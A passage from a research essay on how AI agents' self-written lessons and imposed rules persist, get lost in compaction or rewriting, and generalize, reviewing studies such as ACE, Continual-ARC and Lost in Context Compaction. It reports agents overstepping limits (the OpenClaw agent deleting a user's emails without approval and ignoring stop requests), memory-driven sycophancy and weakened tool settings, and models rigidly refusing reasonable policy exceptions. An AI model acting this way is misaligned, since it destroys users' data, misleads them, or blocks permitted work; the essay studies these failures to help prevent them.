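The four arms therefore need about 1,160 trials in total. If authorship has the same effect on commands and descriptions, researchers can combine the two wordings and need only about half as many. They need roughly twice the 1,160 to test whether the effect of authorship differs by 10 points between the two wordings.

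These numbers assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one lesson are not independent. In DC-Bench, most systems scored either 0 or 100 percent on most scenarios across all five runs, so the extra runs added little information. Using 290 different mistakes would therefore be much better than running 29 mistakes ten times each. Preparing them would probably be the most work in the experiment, because someone has to produce the mistakes and check four versions of every lesson.

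A second round could test whether apparent authorship affects compliance. The harness would use the same text in every trial, telling the agent in half of them that it had written the text and in the other half that a developer had, so half of the labels would be false. If the agent complied more often when it was named as the author, the label would be the cause, and a developer could get the same benefit by changing one line.

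## Whether a lesson is still followed in later sessions

An experiment on authorship can put a lesson directly into the agent's context, but in ordinary work the lesson has to be loaded first, perhaps months after someone wrote it. A lesson can fail to persist even though its text is still stored. The agent may run another migration on the live database while the note about the orders table sits unread in the memory folder, or it may break the rule against such migrations while that rule is in its context.

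### Persistence as a product of four chances

A lesson that persists, and so still changes behavior in a later session, has passed all four steps from a mistake to a different action. The chance of that is

*P* = *p*(written) × *p*(kept) × *p*(loaded) × *p*(followed)

where each factor assumes that the lesson has passed the steps before it. Storage covers only the first two factors.

How much the lesson helps also depends on what the agent would have done anyway. Let *b* be the chance that the agent acts correctly without the lesson, and *g* the chance that it acts correctly when it follows the lesson. If a lesson that fails at any step has no effect, the chance of a correct action changes by

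Δ = *P*(*g* − *b*)

For a good lesson, *g* is close to 1 and Δ is positive. For a wrong or outdated lesson, *g* can be lower than *b*, in which case the more the lesson persists, the worse the agent does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent writes a note after 90 percent of mistakes like the one with the orders table, and 90 percent of those notes survive until the next migration. The agent opens the right file only 30 percent of the time, because it treats the task as a routine test. When it reads the note, it follows it 90 percent of the time.

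| Version | Written | Kept | Loaded | Followed | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Better wording, so the agent always follows the note | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| A reminder to check memory, so the note loads twice as often | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

If the agent would check the host name half the time anyway, the original note raises that to 61 percent, and the reminder raises it to 72 percent. Rewriting the note in stronger language would gain almost nothing here, though a developer who sees the agent repeat its mistake might well try it.

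To find the weak step, a team can test each step separately. It can check whether the note is still in the folder, search the transcripts to see whether the agent opened it, and paste the note into a new session to measure how often the agent follows it once loaded. That rate can also be low. On DC-Bench, an agent with the whole earlier conversation in its context scored only 69 percent.

### How an agent loses its own notes

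A self-written lesson can be lost whenever a model rewrites the memory that contains it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites its entire memory at each step. By step 60 the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had scored without any memory.

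Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse and consider it a risk of any method in which a model rewrites everything. They also describe a slower loss, which they call brevity bias, in which repeated rewriting tends to produce short, generic advice. They cite earlier work in which a system for improving prompts kept producing instructions like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which no longer contained anything specific to the program.

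Their remedy, also called Agentic Context Engineering or ACE, keeps the memory as a list of separate entries, each with an identifier and two counters. It works like this:

1. A generator attempts a task with the list in its context and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. A reflector reads the record of the attempt, with the correct answer if there is one, and extracts lessons. It can refine them over several rounds.
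3. A curator turns the lessons into a small set of entries.
4. Ordinary code, not a model, merges these entries into the list. It adds new ones and updates existing ones in place, including the counts of how often the generator found an entry helpful or harmful.
5. From time to time, the code compares entries by meaning and removes duplicates.

The fourth step prevents collapse because one bad model output can no longer replace the whole memory. The fifth step could still lose information, for instance if two entries about different servers look like duplicates.

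The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three roles. The table gives its average score on AppWorld in percent.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No learned memory | 42.4 |
| ACE, practice on training tasks with correct answers | 59.4 |
| ACE, practice on training tasks without correct answers | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning during the test | 51.9 |
| ACE, learning during the test | 56.1 |
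| ACE, practice first and then learning during the test | 59.5 |

The paper's main comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet uses the last row, which gives ACE an advantage of 7.6 points. Without the practice beforehand, the advantage is 4.2 points. Some of the gain also comes from the reflector and the repeated passes over the practice tasks rather than from itemized updates, since removing both lowered the score from 59.4 to 55.1. On a task of labeling items in financial reports, ACE took 91.5 percent less time than Dynamic Cheatsheet to process the same examples.

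On that financial task, ACE's accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent when it learned during the test without correct answers. In AppWorld, ACE could judge its lessons by whether code ran or failed. The financial task gave it little basis for telling good lessons from bad ones, so a method that carefully preserves entries would preserve the bad ones too.

Small edits can also delete facts that should be kept. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method that looks up the five stored facts closest to each new statement and asks a model whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. For 13.3 percent of the facts in the test, a later search found no version, because the model had deleted facts about people or things that the new statement didn't concern. ACE's merging step adds and updates entries one by one, so it gives the model less opportunity to delete unrelated ones.

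A rewrite can also do damage by combining statements. In another *StaleBench* test, a larger model merged separate statements into small biographies, such as a motorcycle racer's career from Honda in 2000 to Petronas Yamaha in 2021. These averaged 332 characters, compared with 59 for a smaller model's notes. A model reading the biographies answered 61.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 83.3 percent from the shorter notes. The right answer was often still in the text, but the model answering the questions had to pick it out from a list of similar ones.

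### When new tasks displace old lessons

An agent that keeps learning may also lose lessons because its work changes. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash a series of tasks in blocks of 50, each block drawn from a single group of tasks. The tasks included database queries, simulated science experiments, and requests that required calling software functions. Nobody told the agent when the group changed. After each block, the researchers tested the agent on separate tasks from every group.

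They measured forgetting for a group *k* as

*F*ₖ = max(0, *A*ₖ(end of its block) − *A*ₖ(end of the series))

where *A*ₖ is accuracy on that group. They also measured interference, the harm that lessons from earlier blocks do to a group the agent hasn't practiced yet. The table gives averages over four series, in percentage points.

| Method | What it changes | Gain right after practice | Loss from forgetting and interference | Net gain at the end |
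|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Adds lessons to a store and loads the one most similar to the task | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | Rewrites a shared section of the system prompt | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Edits the prompt, memory, skills and code | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

GEPA both learned and lost the most, because every lesson in its shared prompt affects every task. The clearest case involved two groups of requests that used the same functions. In the first, the user had left out necessary details and the agent was supposed to ask for them. In the second, the user had given all the details, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent.

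Before any practice, the agent asked for the missing details in about 4 to 6 percent of the incomplete requests. After practice with GEPA, it asked in 29.8 percent, and its accuracy was 15.5 points above the starting level. The next block contained complete requests, and GEPA replaced the lesson about asking with an instruction to act without asking. On the incomplete requests, the agent then asked only 11.2 percent of the time, and the accuracy gain shrank to 2.5 points. The instruction "Ask only if a required detail is missing" would have suited both kinds of request.

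Unlike GEPA, ReasoningBank kept its old lessons, but it still lost much of their benefit because it often loaded the wrong ones. The complete and incomplete requests were worded so similarly that, by the end, ReasoningBank loaded a lesson from the complete requests for 52 percent of the incomplete ones. Its gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 to 4.5 points. When the two groups had little in common, as with science experiments and database queries, ReasoningBank did not mix up their lessons and showed no forgetting.

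Meta-Harness accepted an edit only if it improved results on current tasks. This check rejected at least half of the edits in two of the series, which limited both learning and forgetting. In another series, it accepted an edit to the prompt, the memory and the skill files that replaced the rule about asking for details in all three at once. The agent's rate of asking fell from 60.8 to 8.5 percent. A check that included a few old tasks would probably have caught this.

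All three methods still left the agent better on average than when it started, but forgetting can be far worse. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026), agents rewrote their own harnesses, first for SWE-Bench, which tests fixing reported bugs, and then for SWT-Bench, which tests writing tests that reproduce them. Afterwards the agents could solve almost none of the SWE-Bench tasks.

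### Rules that weaken while the agent can still read them

A rule in a policy file avoids most of these dangers, since the harness loads the same words at the start of every session. If it fails, it is usually at the last step, when the agent has to follow it. Some rules have no effect from the beginning, like the instruction to challenge participants that Nepal and colleagues found in the career chatbot's prompt. Others work at first but have less effect as the session goes on.

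In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code with a rule about "@tracked" comments like the one Tsuchida and colleagues tested. The odds that the agent added the comment fell by about 5.6 percent with each further function it wrote in a session. At that rate, an agent that starts at 90 percent compliance would be at about 79 percent fifteen functions later (odds of 9 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 3.8). The decline was uneven, though. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. The kind of task mattered more. Compliance differed by 26 points between two tasks that involved similar numbers of functions.

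Models also become less accurate at following rules as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models over 50 turns and found this decline even when the models had only one rule to follow from the first turn. Accuracy fell by up to 12 percent in the simpler conditions. It fell further when users added rules one after another than when they gave all the rules at the start.

Whether a rule requires or forbids something may also affect how long a model keeps following it. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) put 12 models through a scripted session about a faulty web service. Early on, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five banned something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long report on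 the incident.

At turn 5, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of its reports. By turn 16 it did so in 33 percent, though it still included the incident number every time. Two of the three other models with detailed results showed the same pattern, but Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. Failures were predicted by the amount of text in the context, not the number of turns. Repeating the rules restored compliance if it had not already dropped too far.

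The model read these rules in a file it had opened, which is also how an agent reads its own notes, so self-written lessons may fade in the same way. The evidence on whether prohibitions fade is mixed, since they held up well in Mittal's experiment. That uncertainty doesn't apply to the rule about printing the host name, because it requires an action.

For an agent that does short jobs, the next session undoes this fading, because the policy file loads again into a nearly empty context. An agent that works on one task for days doesn't get that reset, and its context fills up until it must be compacted.

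### What compaction leaves out

In February 2026 an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, started deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta. Yue had asked it to suggest what to delete and wait for approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote, in a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. The lost instruction explains how the deletions could begin, but not why the agent continued after Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

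The diagnosis is Yue's own, but a later experiment reproduced this kind of failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions and not act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

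The summary lost the instruction in 75 of 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37 percent). Where the instruction survived, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8 percent). When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore caused most of the deletions, but some happened because the agent did not follow an instruction it still had.

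Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions of this kind into long conversations and agent transcripts. On average, the summaries kept 17 percent of them. Instructions about how to work survived least often. Marking an instruction as important or giving it later in the session helped somewhat, and summaries of much shorter contexts kept far more. In a test of 126 constraints that people had written in software bug reports, no compaction method kept more than 28.6 percent.

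Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that larger models also lose rules. Their agents had to rebuild a program from its behavior while following three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule doesn't come back. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

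The number of compactions hardly affected how well most of these agents did their tasks. They could reread their own code to check their progress, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A developer who watches only task scores won't notice that the rules have been lost. Salle and colleagues did not find that losing the rules led to cheating, since the cheating in their runs started before the first compaction.

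They also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81 percent of users' instructions. It lost about 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. The overall figure is much higher than the 17 percent Wang and colleagues found. The real sessions came from Claude Code, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and inserted instructions that often had little to do with the surrounding text. In both studies, instructions about how to work were especially likely to disappear.

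Whether a rule returns after compaction depends on where it is stored. According to Anthropic's guide to the context window, Claude Code reloads rules in the project's main policy file, but rules tied to certain files are part of the conversation history and get summarized with the rest of it. If the migration rule loads only when the agent opens the migrations folder, compaction removes it until the agent works with a file there again. Claude Code also restores skills, but it cuts long ones off after a fixed length and drops the ones invoked longest ago if the total is too large. The instruction to check the host name therefore belongs at the top of a migration skill.

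Like ACE, the remedy that Wang and colleagues tested keeps important text away from the model that does the rewriting. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. This kept more than 90 percent of the instructions. Given two possible actions, agents chose the compliant one about 54 percent of the time before the change, little better than guessing, and at least 93 percent of the time with the list.

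### When a lesson outlasts the facts

A lesson can also pass all four steps and still do harm because the world has changed since it was written. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated an agent that learns which tool works for which kind of task. Partway through, the tool that used to work stops working and another becomes correct. During this reversal, an agent with no memory succeeded in 30.9 percent of tasks, while one with append-only memory, which adds entries but never retires old ones, succeeded in 21.0 percent.

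Letting new entries overwrite old ones didn't help in that test. The agent recorded a tool only after succeeding with it, so the outdated entry stayed in force until the agent happened to find the new tool. TEPA instead counts the evidence for and against each entry and estimates the chance that it is still valid as

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

where *s* is the number of times later evidence supported the entry and *f* the number of times it contradicted it. The entry leaves active memory when *q* falls below 0.3, but stays in an archive where people can inspect it.

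This estimate alone would change slowly. An entry with ten successes would need 25 contradictions before *q* fell below 0.3 (11/37 ≈ 0.297). TEPA therefore also retires an entry when its recent success rate drops below 0.34. With both tests, success during the reversal was 95.0 percent.

These simulations used fixed programs rather than language models. A fixed program doesn't discount a stored entry as a language model might, so the 21.0 percent describes an agent that relies too much on its memory. Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, by having it read a series of facts, some of which later changed. It answered 58.3 percent of the questions correctly with append-only memory and 89.0 percent with TEPA. Replacing each old fact with the newest one also gave 89.0 percent, so the more elaborate method is useful mainly when nobody announces the change.

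In a simulation of users whose preferences changed, the best version of TEPA did no better overall than having no memory. TEPA also requires identifying which entries are about the same thing, which is easy for "preferred language" but much harder for a lesson like the one about misleading setting names.

A memory system can overwrite an old fact only if it detects that the fact has changed. *MoM* (2026) tested Mem0, a memory product that overwrites old facts, on histories of different lengths. Mem0's rate of outdated answers rose from 43.8 percent on the shortest history to 59.2 percent on the longest. In a related test, Mem0 registered only 8.6 percent of the changes, though its developers designed it for conversations, not long lists of facts. A system that ranked old values lower instead of deleting them had a rate of outdated answers between 4 and 7 percent.

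Some lessons go out of date sooner than others. If the agent wrote down that TEST_DB_URL points to the live database, the note becomes false as soon as someone corrects the setting, and the agent may then refuse to run a harmless test. The advice to check the host name remains sound. An imposed rule can also go out of date, with more dangerous results. If the rule requires the agent to compare the host name with a list of live servers, and nobody adds a new live server to the list, the check will pass when it should fail.

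### Where each kind usually fails

None of these experiments tracked both self-written lessons and imposed rules through all four steps under the same conditions, so they can't show which kind persists better. They do suggest that the two tend to fail at different steps.

| Step | Self-written lesson | Imposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Often right after the mistake, if the agent notices it | Only after a person learns of the mistake and takes the time |
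| Kept | At risk whenever a model merges, shortens or deletes notes | Safe in a file, at risk if the user gave it only in conversation |
| Loaded | Depends on a search or on the agent deciding to look | Usually automatic, except for skills and rules tied to certain files |
| Followed | Can arrive just before it is needed, but with low priority as tool output | Competes with the task and with other rules, and can weaken in long sessions |

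A self-written lesson and an imposed rule could be about equally likely to persist, yet be most likely to fail at different steps. Suppose the chances for the four steps are 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 for the lesson, and 0.4, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.75 for the rule. These invented numbers give a *P* of about 0.29 for the lesson and 0.28 for the rule. The team with the lesson would gain most from improving loading, for example by having the harness search the notes before any migration. The team with the rule would gain most from writing rules down more often, and rewording the policy file would not help with that.

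Self-written lessons and imposed rules are weak at different steps, so a team may be better off using both. If the two lessons in this example failed independently, at least one would affect the agent's behavior 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.71 × 0.72 ≈ 0.49). In practice the figure would be lower because the two share some causes of failure. For example, a migration run on the wrong database leads to neither a note nor a rule if nobody notices it.

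## Whether a lesson carries over to new situations

A lesson can persist for years and still help only with the exact mistake that led to it. The agent that deleted the orders table will next work on a different table, with a different setting, or on something that isn't a migration. A lesson generalizes if it changes behavior correctly in the new situations where it applies and leaves behavior unchanged where it doesn't.

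### Same task, same cause, or neither

The easiest case is the same kind of task with new inputs. Next month the developer asks the agent to try out a migration of the invoices table, and the agent takes the address from STAGING_DB_URL, a setting that also points to the live database. The note still applies, because its advice about the host name doesn't depend on the table or the setting. The rule against migrations on the live database applies too, but it helps only if the agent realizes that the address leads to the live database.

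A lesson is harder to carry over to a different task, even when the mistake has the same cause. Suppose the developer asks the agent to send a trial newsletter to a mailing list named test_recipients, which a colleague has filled with real customers. The agent is again about to trust a name without checking what it refers to. Mailing lists have no host name, so the note helps only if the agent draws the broader point from the story. The rule mentions only migrations and databases, so it doesn't help here.

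In the remaining case, the lesson should not change the outcome. The team has approved a migration of the live database for Sunday night and made a backup, but the rule, taken literally, forbids the migration. The note recommends only a check that takes seconds, so applying the note too widely does less harm.

A lesson can therefore help in one case and hurt in another. Let *f*ᵢ be how often situation *i* comes up and *h*ᵢ the harm that a wrong action does there. Let *b*ᵢ and *g*ᵢ be the chances of a correct action without and with the lesson. On average the lesson prevents harm of

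Σ *f*ᵢ *h*ᵢ (*g*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 database jobs, 5 are migrations with a misleading setting and 10 are approved migrations of the live database. The rule raises the chance of a correct action from 50 to 70 percent on the misleading ones and lowers it from 95 to 40 percent on the approved ones. On average, the agent then gets 1 more of the misleading migrations right and 5.5 more of the approved ones wrong. The rule is still worth having if deleting a table does 50 times as much harm as refusing approved work (1 × 50 − 5.5 = 44.5), but not if the two are equally bad.

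### Puzzles that come back

The most careful test of whether stored lessons carry over comes from *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026). It uses ARC, a family of abstract puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of colored cells into another. Each of 25 rules appeared eight times over 200 rounds, always with a new grid, so an agent could reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. A rule usually came back within a few rounds, but the longest gap was 141 rounds. Each round opened a new conversation, and only what the harness had stored carried over.

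In each round, the agent could ask for demonstrations, which are example grids with their correct outputs, or submit an answer and learn only whether it was right. Each demonstration and each wrong answer used one point of a 16-point budget, with a limit of eight of each. An unsolved puzzle counted as the full 16 points. An agent that solved a puzzle after three demonstrations and one wrong answer therefore used 25 percent of its budget.

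To measure the value of memory, Lenton and colleagues ran each agent a second time and wiped its memory before every puzzle. The share saved is

*S* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀

where *U* is the average share of the budget that the agent used with its memory, and *U*₀ the share it used without. If the agent used 30 percent with memory and 40 percent without, *S* would be 0.25. An agent whose memory is useless scores 0, and one that solves everything at no cost scores 1.

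After the 200 rounds, the researchers froze what the agent had learned and gave it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One used new grids for the 25 familiar rules, and the other used rules the agent had never seen. The unfamiliar rules combine many of the same operations, such as shifting or filling shapes, so something from the earlier puzzles could in principle help. This connection is looser than a shared cause like the one behind the migration and newsletter problems.

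The table gives the share saved by two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. In the rows about notes, both models ran in a harness named prime-agent.

| What carried over between puzzles | Qwen, familiar | Qwen, new | GLM, familiar | GLM, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old demonstrations, which a script replays for free | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| One tested program per rule, which a script saves and runs | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
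| The agent's notes, harness as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| The agent's notes, with a request to save liberally | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| The agent's notes, with guidance on what to save | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GLM's notes, with guidance for both models | 0.34 | −0.05 | – | – |
| Qwen's weights, after training on GLM's replies | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

Without guidance, both agents did worse on familiar rules than a script that only replayed old demonstrations. GLM's saving of 0.12 could be due to chance, although its average over three complete runs was a clearer 0.25. The guidance told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, store it under the puzzle's name and reuse it. With this guidance, GLM saved 0.74, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in three different harnesses. Qwen still saved nothing measurable.

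So an imposed rule about what to store made the stronger models' self-written lessons far more useful. But the rule was very specific and described almost the same procedure as the script that saves programs. The people who wrote it knew the benchmark, whereas a developer seldom knows in advance what form a useful lesson will take.

### Good rules that the agent never saw

GLM had worked out the puzzles. By the end of the first run, it had written 106 notes, including a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzles. But prime-agent showed only six notes at the start of each round, and it selected them without information about which puzzle was coming. GLM returned 154 times to a puzzle it already had a note about, but that note was among the six shown only 40 times.

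On those 40 returns, GLM used 10.6 percent of its budget and solved every puzzle. On the other 114, it used 23.7 percent, close to the 24.7 percent it used on returns with its memory wiped. Nobody assigned the notes at random, so the 40 puzzles may have been somewhat easier. Still, much of what looked like poor learning was a failure at the loading step.

Other harnesses had different faults. With GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent kept a note for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, which the agent never did in 600 sessions. Hermes-agent loaded its skills on nearly every return, but they contained general advice that didn't make the puzzles cheaper to solve. When asked to save liberally, the agent in OpenClaw wrote dozens of notes named after particular puzzles, but opened the right one on only one of 329 returns.

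Lenton and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's lessons. GLM played the whole series and left Qwen its notes and programs. When only GLM had the guidance, Qwen saved 0.01 and opened the program for its puzzle seven times in the last 50 rounds. When Qwen had the guidance too, it opened the program in 30 of those 50 rounds. The program gave the right answer in 27 of the 30, but Qwen solved only 17, so some lessons also failed because Qwen didn't use the right answer it had been given.

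They then removed the loading problem by putting all 71 of GLM's files, about 89,000 tokens, into every prompt. Qwen's saving on familiar rules rose to 0.64, more than it got from training. The notes held the answers to old puzzles but gave no measurable help in finding new rules, where Qwen saved 0.02.

To test whether an agent could store something more general, the researchers asked GLM to keep a library of small functions that many puzzles could share. GLM stored 75 functions, and all 25 of its programs used the library, but 21 of those programs just called one function that contained the whole solution. The researchers then gave GLM the functions from which the familiar puzzles had been built. It used them in fewer than one in ten puzzles, and again there was no saving on new rules. Across all these variants, notes produced only one benefit on new puzzles that held up over repeated runs,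 a saving of 0.08 from GLM's own notes in the unmodified harness.

Training helped on new puzzles, with a saving of 0.29. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness, since untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in prime-agent and 31 without it. After training it solved around 50, so it had also improved at the puzzles themselves.

These results may not hold for other tasks. Grid puzzles are close to the worst case for carrying lessons over, because each puzzle has a new rule and finding it is almost all of the difficulty. Most runs used small or inexpensive models on the easiest of the three ARC editions, and Lenton and colleagues expect that stronger models may do better. The first author's employer builds agent systems, but not any of the harnesses in the study.

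### Advice that moved between coding tasks

Written lessons carried over a little between programming tasks, which have more in common with one another. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini attempt tasks from six programming benchmarks, ranging from short contest problems to machine-learning research. A model then turned each attempt into four kinds of memories. On each benchmark, the agent saw three memories at a time, all from the other benchmarks.

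The agent solved 52.3 percent of the tasks in at least one of three tries without memory. It solved 53.4 percent with raw records of commands and their output, 53.8 percent with extracted workflows, 54.6 percent with summaries that analyzed the attempt, and 56.0 percent with general insights. With insights, it solved about 18 more tasks out of roughly 490 than it did without memory. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points from insights. The gains are modest, but unlike the puzzle results, they come from lessons about different kinds of task.

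The lessons that carried over were mostly about how to work, such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes and testing them. Specific programming techniques accounted for only 5.5 percent of the cases in which memory turned a failure into a success. One insight from contest problems was to write a short test of each fix. With this advice, the agent repaired a bug in Django, a large web framework, that it had failed to repair without this advice.

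Details from one task could do harm in another. One agent copied commands from the record of a different machine-learning task and ran into an error. To test whether detail was the problem, Kim and colleagues compared insights that revealed their original task with insights that didn't. The more general insights scored 1.1 points higher, a difference too small to settle the question. Some general advice also caused mistakes. Agents trusted their own superficial tests because they had a memory recommending testing, or followed a familiar routine that the new task ruled out.

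For the database example, this suggests storing the procedure along with the record of what happened. "Check what a name points to before changing anything through it" could help with the newsletter, whereas the full record of Monday's session probably wouldn't. But an agent can also apply advice that general to tasks where it doesn't fit.

### Memories that turn up in the wrong task

In *Learning*-style benchmarks, a lesson that doesn't fit the situation usually leads to a failed task. In a personal assistant it may do more harm, because the assistant's memory covers the user's whole life. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with truthful, harmless memories about a user, such as a habit or a belief. The tests used OpenClaw and three memory systems that developers can add to their own agents.

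They looked for three kinds of failure. In leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life influences an unrelated task, such as when a medical condition turns up in a work email. In sycophancy, the agent sides with the user's stored opinion on a question that calls for an objective answer. In tool-call drift, a personal trait changes a setting in a professional task, such as how thoroughly a tool checks its data. The table gives failure rates in percent for OpenClaw, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

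| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy, no memory | Sycophancy, with memory | Tool calls, no memory | Tool calls, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 79.5 | 30.5 | 88.0 | 31.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 18.0 | 51.0 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.0 | 25.0 | 33.5 | 48.6 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 28.6 | 37.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 35.5 | 20.0 | 42.5 | 45.7 | 82.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 | 22.9 | 77.1 |

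Memory made sycophancy and tool calls worse for every model. According to the paper's introduction, tool calls failed only 5.1 percent of the time without memory, but the failure rates in its detailed results average about 39 percent. With memory, the average failure rate was 61 percent in OpenClaw and between 70 and 76 percent in the three memory systems. The increase from 39 percent is large, but much smaller than an increase from 5.1 percent would be.

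The tool-call scenarios came from Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. In one of them, the agent has to merge a large product catalog into a live system, and its memory records that the user skims novels quickly. The agent sets the tool's validation to "quick" when it should be "comprehensive". In their own tests of eight models, memories like this one shifted 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings toward a worse value, while neutral memories shifted 5 to 12 percent.

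Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often store a preference as a general instruction, without the circumstances it came from. For example, a system could store a remark about skimming novels as "prefers speed". The preference then applies to everything, which is a different problem from consolidation, which can make a lesson too vague to help.

They also found that personal memories shifted the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, in the same direction as explicit orders to be fast or frugal. When they pushed that activity in the opposite direction, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases that had gone wrong. For this model at least, a description of the user worked much like a command. Descriptive notes may therefore offer less protection against over-application than their wording suggests.

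None of these numbers measures how often this happens in ordinary use. Dabas and colleagues revised each scenario up to four times to make the failure as strong as possible. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose *PersistBench* supplied the tests of leakage and sycophancy, also searched for cases that made models fail. The results do show that a model can fail this way even when no attacker is involved and every memory is true.

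Loading fewer memories reduces leakage and sycophancy, but it also excludes useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues let a memory into the context only if its text was similar enough to the user's question. At their strictest setting, leakage fell from 50 percent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 percent, but the agent failed on 97 percent of the questions that required a memory, up from 20 percent. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a memory belongs in a task. Zhang and colleagues trained a small filter to screen each memory against the current request. With GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw, the filter reduced leakage from 27.0 to 3.5 percent, and a general test of memory use showed no loss.

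All of these memories are about the user, not the agent's own mistakes. But agents store both kinds in the same way, and some user preferences are instructions about how the agent should act. If a user tells an assistant to stop asking for confirmation when it books restaurants, and the assistant saves only "don't ask for confirmation", it may run Sunday's migration without asking.

### Rules without exceptions

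An agent can also apply an imposed rule too strictly, even on the kind of task the rule was meant for. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 models six everyday policies, each with a case just outside it. In one, a shopper is buying flour for a friend's birthday cake, and the friend has set a limit of $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people, 92.3 percent would buy it, while the models almost always refused.

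People also considered how far a case exceeded the limit. In an example about a restaurant's delivery radius, 59.6 percent approved an address a hundredth of a mile outside it, while 90.6 percent refused one 15 miles outside. Most models refused both. Gemini models were the most flexible, but in most cases they still refused more often than people did.

The models may have been right to be strict. The people in the study didn't have to answer to the company whose policy they were bending, and the only choices were to grant the exception or refuse it, whereas a working agent can often ask. A company might well prefer an agent that refuses too often when a rule protects a live database, but probably not when a customer wants to return a torn shirt.

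Asking a model to think about ethics didn't make it more flexible. When told to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, GPT-4o defended the literal reading, answering that an extra cent could upset the friend and damage trust. Fine-tuning on people's explanations of their decisions did carry over to new scenarios, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than the text.

### Reasons or bare commands

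A rule might generalize better if its author says what it is for. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, recommends giving a reason with every rule and argues that agents will then comply in a wider range of contexts. The argument is that nobody can list every situation in advance, but an agent that knows what a rule protects can recognize an unforeseen threat to the same thing. It can also tell when nothing is at stake. An agent that reads "Never run a migration on the live database, because a mistake there destroys customers' orders" has reason to be cautious about a bulk deletion, even though that isn't a migration.

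To support this, the proposal cites research showing that people in organizations follow rules more consistently when they understand them, but models may differ. A more direct objection is that an agent can use the reason for a rule to argue itself out of following it, which is harder to do with a bare command. For example, it might decide that the orders are safe because a backup exists, without checking that the backup works.

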